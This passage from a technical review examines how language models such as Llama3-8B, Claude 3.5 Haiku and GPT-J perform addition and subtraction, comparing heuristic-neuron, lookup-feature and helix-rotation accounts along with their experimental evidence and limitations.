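2. Multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. For "226-68=", this is the logit of "158". The product measures how much the neuron helps the right answer on that prompt. For rules about a single operand, skip this step.
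3. List all the prompts that fit the rule. With numbers up to 300, there are 4,216 of them.
4. List the 4,216 prompts with the highest values from step 2.
5. Divide the number of prompts that appear on both lists by 4,216. If the score is at least 0.6, which here means 2,530 shared prompts, label the neuron with the rule.

Step 2 excludes neurons that fire on the right prompts but raise the logits of the wrong numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested every top neuron against every rule this way, and a neuron could receive several labels. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons received at least one label.

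There is no independent record of what each neuron does, so the researchers set the threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different values produced. The threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that fired at random would score about 0.09 on that rule. Half of all additions have an even first number, so it would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", and a neuron that fired somewhat more often for even numbers would score 0.6.

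There are also many rules a neuron could match. The researchers used 11 divisors from 2 to 15 for the modulo type, which gives 83 possible remainders. Each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result, so this type alone contains 249 rules. The 91% figure is therefore partly due to the flexibility of the test, and it would be more informative alongside the share of unimportant neurons that pass. The labels still carry some information, since luck can't plausibly explain ten multiples of 13 in a row, but many may be rough descriptions of neurons that do something more complicated.

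### Removing the rules

If the labels are accurate, removing the neurons with one label should mainly reduce accuracy on prompts that fit that rule. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues sampled 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that do not. They set the activations of all neurons with that label to zero and ran the prompts again. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95% to about 66%. Accuracy on the other prompts generally fell less. General disruption from the zeroing should affect both sets, so comparing them helps separate it from the effect of removing those particular neurons.

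The researchers give two reasons why most answers stay correct when a rule is removed. First, many neurons don't fire on some of the prompts that fit their label, as the 0.6 threshold allows. A neuron for even first numbers may not fire on "226-68=", so removing it doesn't affect the answer to that prompt. Second, the remaining rules still favour the right answer. In the table of scores for 158, deleting either range rule or the remainder rule leaves 158 with the highest total. Only deleting the rule "ends in 8" creates a three-way tie between 152, 155 and 158.

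In the second experiment, the researchers therefore removed neurons from many rules at once, choosing them separately for each prompt. For "226-68=", they listed the rules that fit its two numbers and its result, and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules do not fit the prompt. Accuracy fell much further after the targeted removal in all four models. The effect was larger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Llama3-70B's size and more modern training.

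The knockouts are the best evidence for the account, because the numbers in a prompt and the neurons' labels are enough to predict which neurons the model needs to answer it. But part of this effect follows from how the researchers assigned the labels. They matched a neuron to a rule by finding the prompts on which it is most active or helps the answer most. Removing a neuron does more damage on those prompts than on prompts where it is almost inactive, whatever the neurons are computing together. The knockouts therefore confirm that the neurons matter where they fire, but provide less support for the claim that they work independently of one another.

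### The rules during training

A model might learn simple rules first and replace them with a proper method later, or it might start with a different method and still partly rely on it after training. Nikankin and colleagues could check because the developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from many points in its training. They examined 13 copies, starting with the earliest that did well on arithmetic, at step 23,000, and continuing every 10,000 steps to the end of training at step 143,000.

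The share of the final model's neurons that already had their final label grew gradually across successive copies saved during training. Each intermediate copy also contained rule neurons that the final model lacks, but the neurons it shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution to performance.

The researchers then repeated the prompt-by-prompt removal on every copy, using 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, whereas removing random rule neurons reduced it much less. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely".

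That conclusion is best supported for the model tested, Pythia-6.9B. At the end of its training, Pythia gets only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, so we wouldn't expect it to contain a reliable method of adding. Llama3-8B gets 97% and 96% right, so Pythia's development is weak evidence about how Llama3-8B learned arithmetic. The analysis also skips the first 23,000 training steps, by which point Pythia can already do some arithmetic.

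### Whether many rules exclude an algorithm

The evidence against memorisation is strong. There are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, and 3,200 neurons in the later layers are enough to answer most of them correctly. The labelled neurons also respond to broad classes of sums, which would not happen if the model stored each sum separately.

It is harder to show that Llama3-8B does not use an algorithm. Suppose it did subtract by columns. For 226−68, it would compute a units digit of 8 and borrow, then a tens digit of 5 and borrow again, then a hundreds digit of 1. Because the model has to produce the answer as a single token, it would then have to find the number with these three digits. Some neurons would raise the logits of all numbers ending in 8, others those with 5 in the tens place, and others those with 1 in the hundreds place. The matching procedure would label them all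 as digit-pattern heuristics, and removing the group for 8 would damage subtractions whose result ends in 8, just as in the first knockout experiment.

Such a model would differ in its intermediate steps, particularly borrowing. A neuron that fires exactly when the units column requires a borrow fits none of the five types, so the procedure could not have labelled it. It would have been among the 9% of top neurons without a label, about 290 for each operation. The researchers inspected unlabelled neurons by eye and saw no clear patterns. A borrowing neuron would have produced a conspicuous pattern, a small triangle repeated every ten numbers in both directions, so the absence of one is some evidence that the model does not borrow. This evidence is not conclusive, because the information about borrowing could be spread over many neurons that each look like noise.

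Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of rules as unordered, but their distinction between direct and indirect heuristics implies some order. If indirect heuristics prepare information for later layers, the direct ones depend on them. The 16 labelled neurons that the researchers print as examples also suggest an order. Six are in layers 16 and 17, and five of these have labels about the operands. The other ten are in layer 21 or later, and all of them have at least one label about the result. This sample is tiny, but it is consistent with the model first sorting the inputs and then working out properties of the answer. Both knockout experiments removed neurons from all the later layers at once, so they could not show whether the neurons in layer 24 depend on those in layer 17.

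The word "heuristic" can also be too broad to be informative. An MLP layer is by construction a sum of neurons that each apply a fairly simple function to their input, so a loose enough definition would make any computation in a transformer a collection of heuristics, including an exact algorithm. The claim that a model adds using heuristics therefore needs a limit on how the rules interact, for example that removing one leaves the others working as before. Nikankin and colleagues contrast their account with a single cohesive algorithm, but they do not test such a limit directly.

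They also argue from accuracy that the model does not use a true algorithm, which would get every sum right. Llama3-8B gets about 3% of its additions wrong, or some 2,700 sums. They attribute these errors less to missing rules than to rules that promote the right answer too weakly. However, a network can carry out a sound algorithm imprecisely, so errors alone do not prove that it has none. They also draw a comparison with a model of the board game Othello, in which other researchers had found many heuristics. They argue that a set of rules could cover all the legal moves in Othello, but that no heuristic is likely to cover every possible arithmetic result.

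The researchers acknowledge that their categories reflect human judgement, and that the unlabelled neurons may follow rules nobody has thought to look for. The labels may also misdescribe the neurons that did match. The neuron that responds to remainders from 5 to 25 after division by 50 is active for about 20 numbers and inactive for about 30, in a repeating pattern. This fits the label, but a neuron that followed a wave with a period of 50 would behave the same way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that three Llama models each reuse a set of such neurons across written sums, word problems and code, but it adopts the same categories and threshold of 0.6. It therefore adds support for the importance of the neurons but little for the names of the rules.

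The other limitation Nikankin and colleagues stress is that all four models read a number such as 226 as one token. Column methods need separate digits, which a model receives directly if it reads 226 as 2, 2 and 6. A model that writes its answer digit by digit can also work out part of the result at each step. The researchers say the same analysis might lead to different conclusions for such models.

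## Parallel paths and lookup features: 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nikankin and colleagues identified neurons that favour numbers ending in 8, but did not show how those neurons detect that 226−68 ends in 8. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 trace this kind of step for the sum 36+59. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit separately, then combines the two.

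### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

The cross-layer transcoder, the second network that imitates the model's MLPs, is made of units called features. Each feature is rarely active, and many respond to something a person can name. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, the features in that layer have the activations

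$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds the feature's threshold and replaces any other value with zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output adds up what the features in this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training moves this estimate towards the MLP's real output and penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

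When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test passages. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors at each layer and position, and reuse the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original model's run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections don't carry over to other prompts.

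With attention and normalisation frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The influences on $t$ add up to the value that it compares with its threshold. As an invented example, suppose a feature with a threshold of 4 receives 2 from "the first number ends in 6" and 3 from "the second number ends in 9". It fires, because the total is 5, but neither input would have been enough alone.

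An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the answer. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers discard the parts with the least influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and the smaller graph accounts for about 20% less of the model's behaviour. They then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

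### What each feature responds to

To find out what the features do, the researchers drew an operand plot for every feature active at the "=" token, covering all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". Claude 3.5 Haiku answers all of them correctly, and the 18-layer model answers 98.6%. The 18-layer model needs the "calc:" prefix to do well, but Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't.

For most features, researchers have to guess the meaning from a sample of texts on which the feature fires. Within this set of sums, no guessing is needed because an operand plot covers every case. The types of feature that matter for 36+59 look different from one another on the plot. The last column gives the number of sums on which a perfectly clean version of each type would fire.

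| The feature detects | Pattern on the operand plot | Sums out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The second number ends in 9 | Ten thin stripes | 1,000 |
| The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | A grid of separate points | 100 |
| The sum is near 92 (say, 90 to 94) | A diagonal band | 465 |
| The sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonals, ten apart | 1,000 |
| The sum ends in 95 | One diagonal, and a short one for 195 | 100 |

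### From 36 and 59 to 95

At the tokens "36" and "59", some features respond to the exact number, others to its last digit, and others to its rough size. Attention heads carry this information to the "=" token, where features such as "add something near 57" and "add something that ends in 9" become active. The graph then splits into parallel paths.

On the magnitude path, "add something near 57" feeds a feature that fires when the model adds a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature feeds one for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, "add something that ends in 9" feeds the 6+9 feature, which fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The 6+9 feature feeds one for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also show a path of intermediate precision, which helps estimate the size of the sum. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of "95".

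Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of inputs lookup-table features, since each works like one entry in a table. They conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. That table has only 55 entries if order does not matter, while the full set of sums has 10,000. The model uses the 6+9 entry for 36+59, 16+29 and 86+9. A table for rough sizes is also small, because each entry covers a block of neighbouring numbers.

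The 6+9 feature also raises the logits of numbers ending in 5 without going through a later feature. In this respect it resembles the direct heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found among neurons. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

The graph describes a single prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections that do not depend on the prompt. The virtual weight between two features measures how well what one writes matches what the other reads. Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, and many strongly connected pairs never fire together. They therefore kept only the features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6+9 and for 7+8. The 18-layer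 model has similar but less precise families of addition features.

These connections add an order to the "bag of heuristics". Features that describe the inputs feed lookup features, which feed features that describe the sum, so Ameisen and colleagues propose the name "Graph of Heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues could not test for such an order with their knockouts.

### Why a rough size and a last digit are enough

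An estimate of 92 is wrong, and 20 of the 199 possible sums from 0 to 198 end in 5. Together, though, the estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the answer, as the long and short waves are in GPT-2 XL. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 selects 95. An estimate of 89 would select 85, which is wrong by ten.

A model can do this without rounding by adding the two signals as logits. In this illustration with invented numbers, the size signal lowers a candidate's logit by 0.5 for each unit of distance from the estimate, and the last-digit signal adds 4 to the logit of every number ending in 5.

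| Candidate | Last-digit signal | Total if the estimate is 92 | Total if the estimate is 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 89 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 95 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 105 | 4 | −2.5 | −4 |

The answer also depends on the strength of the signals. If the last-digit signal added only 1, the model would answer 92, since 95 would have a total of −0.5. If the size signal were nearly flat, 85, 95 and 105 would all have similar probabilities.

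The estimate also has to stay this accurate after the model combines two rough numbers. If the model treats 36 as 33 and 59 as 57, the errors add up to 5, and the estimate is 90, equally close to 85 and 95. If it treats 59 as 62 instead, the errors cancel. This may be why the graph contains size features of several widths, since estimates from a few broad features alone would often fall outside the window.

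### Why the last digit needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a model can't add with the simplest circuit, a single layer of features that read both numbers and detect properties of the sum, such as "the sum is 5". Such features would violate what they call the parallelogram constraint. If a unit fires for 1+4 and for 2+3, it must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which sums to 5.

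The proof only needs the fact that the two numbers reach the unit as separate contributions. Let $p(x)$ be what the first number adds to the unit's input and $q(y)$ what the second number adds, and let $c$ be a constant. Before the threshold, the unit's value is

$$f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$$

Adding the values for the two sums that equal 5 gives

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2c = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

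If the unit fires for 1+4 and 2+3, its values for both are above its threshold $\theta$, so they total more than $2\theta$. The values for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above $\theta$. The unit therefore also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

A unit for a single pair of inputs avoids the problem. For 6+9, the unit can give a weight of 1 to a first number ending in 6 and to a second number ending in 9, and a weight of 0 to any other digit, with a threshold of 1.5. A later unit can then add the outputs of the units for 6+9, 7+8 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5. The lookup features are the intermediate step between the inputs and this later unit.

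Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6+9 feature as responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order. By the same argument, a unit that reads the two numbers directly and fires for both 6+9 and 9+6 must also fire for 6+6 or 9+9. The 6+9 feature must therefore either build on earlier features at the "=" token or fire on some sums that don't fit its label.

The constraint also depends on the type of neuron. Ameisen and colleagues apply it to the neurons of their models as well as to the transcoder's features. Many open models have gated neurons instead, whose activation Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write as $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. Each of them obeys the constraint, but their product need not. Here is an invented case in which $\sigma$ simply replaces negative values with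 zero:

| Sum | $g$ | $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2+3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1+3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2+4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

This neuron has a positive activation only when the sum is 5. The constraint is therefore a good reason to expect lookup features in a transcoder, but a weaker one in the Llama models, which have gated neurons.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

An attribution graph describes the replacement, so its claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku need testing in the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues took one group of features at a time, set its activations to the negative of their normal values, and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer to 36+59:

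| Suppressed features | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", on the first number | 98 |
| "Ends in 9", on the second number | 91 |
| 6+9 lookup features | Spread over a range of 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider band |

Suppressing either input's last-digit feature shut down the whole last-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the inputs' rough-size features had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

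The answer 98 looks as though the model took the last digit from 9+9 and kept the tens digit of the original sum. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

The answer 98 is also evidence about the size estimate. If the estimate were exactly 92 and the last digit 8, the nearest candidate would be 88, which is 4 away, while 98 is 6 away. An estimate between 93 and 96 would be consistent with all three answers (95, 98 and 91), assuming that suppressing the last-digit features doesn't move it. The combined size signal is therefore probably closer to the true sum than the label "near 92" suggests. The spread over a range of 5 also suggests this, because it is only half as wide as the window that the last digit needs.

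The effects on later features are weaker evidence than the effects on the answer. The researchers suppress a feature by fixing the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at their altered values and keeping the attention weights from the normal run. A feature's direct influence on the next one is then nearly certain to match the graph, because the graph uses the same weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important check.

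The researchers often have to push features to negative values to change the output, because setting them to zero has too little effect. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The model never produces negative feature values on its own, so an answer like 91 may partly reflect the disruption.

### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so its features miss about a fifth of what the MLPs do. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which influence other features but which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call this part "dark matter" and accept that their circuits are only partial descriptions. They found clear mechanisms in addition, but the error nodes could hide another path.

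Lindsey and colleagues also chose which cases to publish. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. This selection is less of a concern for addition, because the operand plots and virtual weights cover all 10,000 sums. But all the interventions they describe on plain sums use 36+59. Sums such as 36+52, which needs no carry, or 5+59, which has a one-digit number, could depend on the two paths to different degrees.

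Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question and found that, for such questions, this hides the most interesting part of the computation. They argue that the limitation matters less when attention isn't central. Addition is probably such a case, since Mamidanna and colleagues found that a few heads in Llama 3 8B just copy the numbers to the last position.

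Lindsey and colleagues also wrote the labels and formed the groups by hand. They first mistook a 6+9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because in ordinary text a 5 often followed the places where it fired. The operand plot revealed the mistake, since a 6+9 feature doesn't fire for 7+8. To avoid fitting the labels to the results, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. But a group chosen in advance can still contain features that do different things.

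Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement model predicts the real model's response to interventions in general. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Longer chains of features, such as the one from "ends in 6" to 95, are therefore less certain than single links.

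### Whether the transcoder could invent the lookup features

The 6+9 feature is a unit of the transcoder, which only has to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs and could do so with different steps from theirs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which this happens. Its network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two units per input, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units.

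Olah then set about 5% of the training data to a single input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an additional feature that fired on this one input and produced the entire output for it. The network itself has no unit for this input. The transcoder learned the extra feature because training penalises active features, and the penalty is smaller for one than for three. The effect depends on both the repeated data and this penalty. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input, the extra feature disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary.

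The 6+9 feature resembles Olah's extra feature because both respond to a combination of inputs. But Olah's network doesn't have to combine its inputs, while Claude 3.5 Haiku must combine the two numbers somewhere, because the last digit of 36+59 depends on both. The transcoder is therefore unlikely to have introduced the combining step. It could, however, have split a smoother computation that covers all digits at once into separate features, such as one for 6+9 and another for 7+8. Olah notes that many discrete features can closely approximate a continuous structure, and he sees this mainly as making the model harder to understand. But a lookup table and a smooth computation are also different explanations of how the model adds.

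A study of another numerical task suggests that transcoders can split a broad computation into narrow pieces. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a transcoder on GPT-2 Small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in this model that favour years later than the starting year. The transcoder also had features that favour later years, but some were much narrower. One contributed to the prediction only when the starting year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. Goodfire remarks that some of these features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do. But the researchers selected the features using a single prompt with 11 as the starting year, which favours features specialised in years near 11. The feature for 11 also fired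 more broadly in ordinary text.

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave steps out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, such a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The training penalty favors this because it grows with the overall length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes equally to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate features incur four times the penalty. For 36+59, this bias could hide steps between the lookup features and the answer. It can't remove the lookup step, because the parallelogram constraint applies to the transcoder's own features.

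In the most detailed check so far, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features with neurons in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features match a single neuron in what they read and write. These neuron features make up about half or more of all feature activity in late layers. They also tend to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The other features varied more between runs and did not match the way the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

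Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on two-word phrases is especially relevant to lookup features. They looked for units that detect one of 1,500 such phrases. In its most strongly activating text, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for the best single neuron was close to zero. A transcoder can therefore have a dedicated feature for a combination that no single neuron in the model detects. The feature could still reflect something the model computes, because many neurons together could detect the phrase, and the same might be true of the 6+9 feature.

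Some evidence also supports transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model whose true features were known by design. The output vectors of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a layer's activity without modelling how the layer computes it. So the transcoder recovered much of the real structure, but with sizeable errors.

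To help settle the status of the 6+9 feature, researchers could check whether it reappears in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, and whether it corresponds to a neuron or a small group of neurons. Only Anthropic can run these checks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model's weights are not public. Outside researchers can run them on open models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for drawing attribution graphs, with examples for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

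## The rival account: adding by rotation

If the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are fragments of a smoother computation, rotation is the leading candidate for that computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed it in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (February 2025), a month before Anthropic published its work on 36+59. In their account, a model stores each number as a point on a helix and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

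Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They put a short instruction before each sum, and GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used bare prompts and larger numbers, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got less than a third of the additions right. Some of the disagreement between the two accounts may therefore come from testing the same model on an easier task that it does well and a harder one that it does badly. Most of the detailed results on rotation are for GPT-J, whose neurons have no gates and are easier to interpret.

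### A number as a point on a helix

A helix has the shape of a spiral staircase. Someone climbing it keeps returning to the same position on the circle, but higher up. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version has four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, that share a single height. The vector for the number $a$ is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

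$B(a)$ is a list of nine values: the number itself and a cosine and sine for each period. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight vary. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fit separately at each layer, turns this list into a vector in the residual stream.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when the researchers analysed GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 359. They added a period of 100, partly because that component was large and partly because we count in tens. The analysis is somewhat fragile, since the peak at period 2 disappears when they include 360. GPT-J also seems to store three-digit numbers differently, with a sharp break at 100, so the helix describes only the numbers below 100.

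A formula can fit a set of vectors well and still miss what the model uses. To check for this, the researchers ran GPT-J on sums such as "21+59=" and replaced the activity at 21 with the vector that the formula gives for 36. They then measured how far the logit of 95, the answer to 36+59, rose. For comparison, they separately inserted the actual activity for 36, its nine principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most), the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. They did the same for five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit, at whichever layer each method worked best.

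| Task | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial | Circles only | Actual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 6.83 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, whole part | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 4.34 | 6.70 |

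On addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual activity, and the principal components recover 73%. This is strong evidence for the helix, because its only input is the number 36, while the principal components come from the real vector for 36. The circles without the line do nearly as well.

The helix does worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and, narrowly, the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the vectors contain structure the helix leaves out, but that addition depends mainly on the helix. Three other checks support their conclusion about addition. The helix still beat the principal components when they fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It had no useful effect when they fitted it to the numbers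 in a shuffled order. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

### The Clock algorithm

The method for adding on these circles has the name Clock, because it is how we read a clock: three hours after ten is one. The model adds the angles of the two numbers on each circle and drops any full turns. For 36+59, this gives:

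| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to find 95 if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, and the circles with shorter periods guard against small errors. 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs the line, or some other size signal, to tell them apart.

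Since adding the two vectors themselves gives the wrong angle, the model has to multiply:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

With $x$ = 216° and $y$ = 324°, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.81 and both sines are −0.59. The first line gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5.

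An MLP without gates never multiplies two parts of its input directly, but it can use curved activation functions to approximate their product. If one neuron squared $\cos x + \cos y$ and another squared $\cos x - \cos y$, the difference between their outputs would be $4\cos x\cos y$. Real neurons don't square their inputs, but many together can approximate a product in this way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with a nearly perfect fit ($R^2$ = 0.997). Then they added pairs of numbers using their positions on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, against more than 80% for GPT-J. The test is preliminary, but it shows that adding along a line would need a lot of precision.

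### Which layers and neurons do the work in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The researchers sorted the components by the total effect of patching each one and by the effect when the change reaches only the final logits, bypassing all later components. In layers 14 to 18, most of an MLP's effect passes through later components, and the helix for the sum fits the MLP's output increasingly well. From layer 19 on, more of the effect goes straight to the logits and the fit gets worse. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them deliver the two numbers, five pass the sum to the logits, and four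 do some of both.

At the last position, the helix for the sum also fits the whole residual stream. At some layers, its nine values recover more of the effect than 27 principal components do. This is the most direct evidence for the Clock, and it appears in all three models, though more weakly in Llama3.1-8B.

They then looked at single neurons. With about 1% of them (4,587) running normally and the rest fixed at their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. For each of these neurons, they took the input that it receives before its activation function and fitted it with a line and four waves in each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$:

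$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The formula fits each neuron's inputs across 10,000 sums with only 27 adjustable values. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs to the same neurons. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend more on the terms in $a$ and $b$, and later neurons more on those in $a+b$, which matches the order found for whole MLPs. The late neurons often raise and lower number logits with the same period as the wave they respond to, but in patterns more complicated than a simple wave.

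Kantamneni and Tegmark showed helices for the two input numbers and for their sum, but they could not isolate the multiplication that turns the input helices into the sum helix. They hypothesize that the model uses the trigonometric identity.

### Networks trained only to add

The idea came from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 70 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, which it soon memorised. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it suddenly began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

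The trained network placed the numbers on circles with five main frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that it scored each candidate answer $c$ with a sum of waves, roughly

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The five waves all peak together only where $c$ is the right answer. This formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and using it in place of the network's own output further reduced the average error on unseen sums. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The combined output of the neurons also contained the products from the identity. For one frequency, it was 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* − 43.6 sin *x* sin *y*, where the two coefficients are close to the exact equality that the identity requires.

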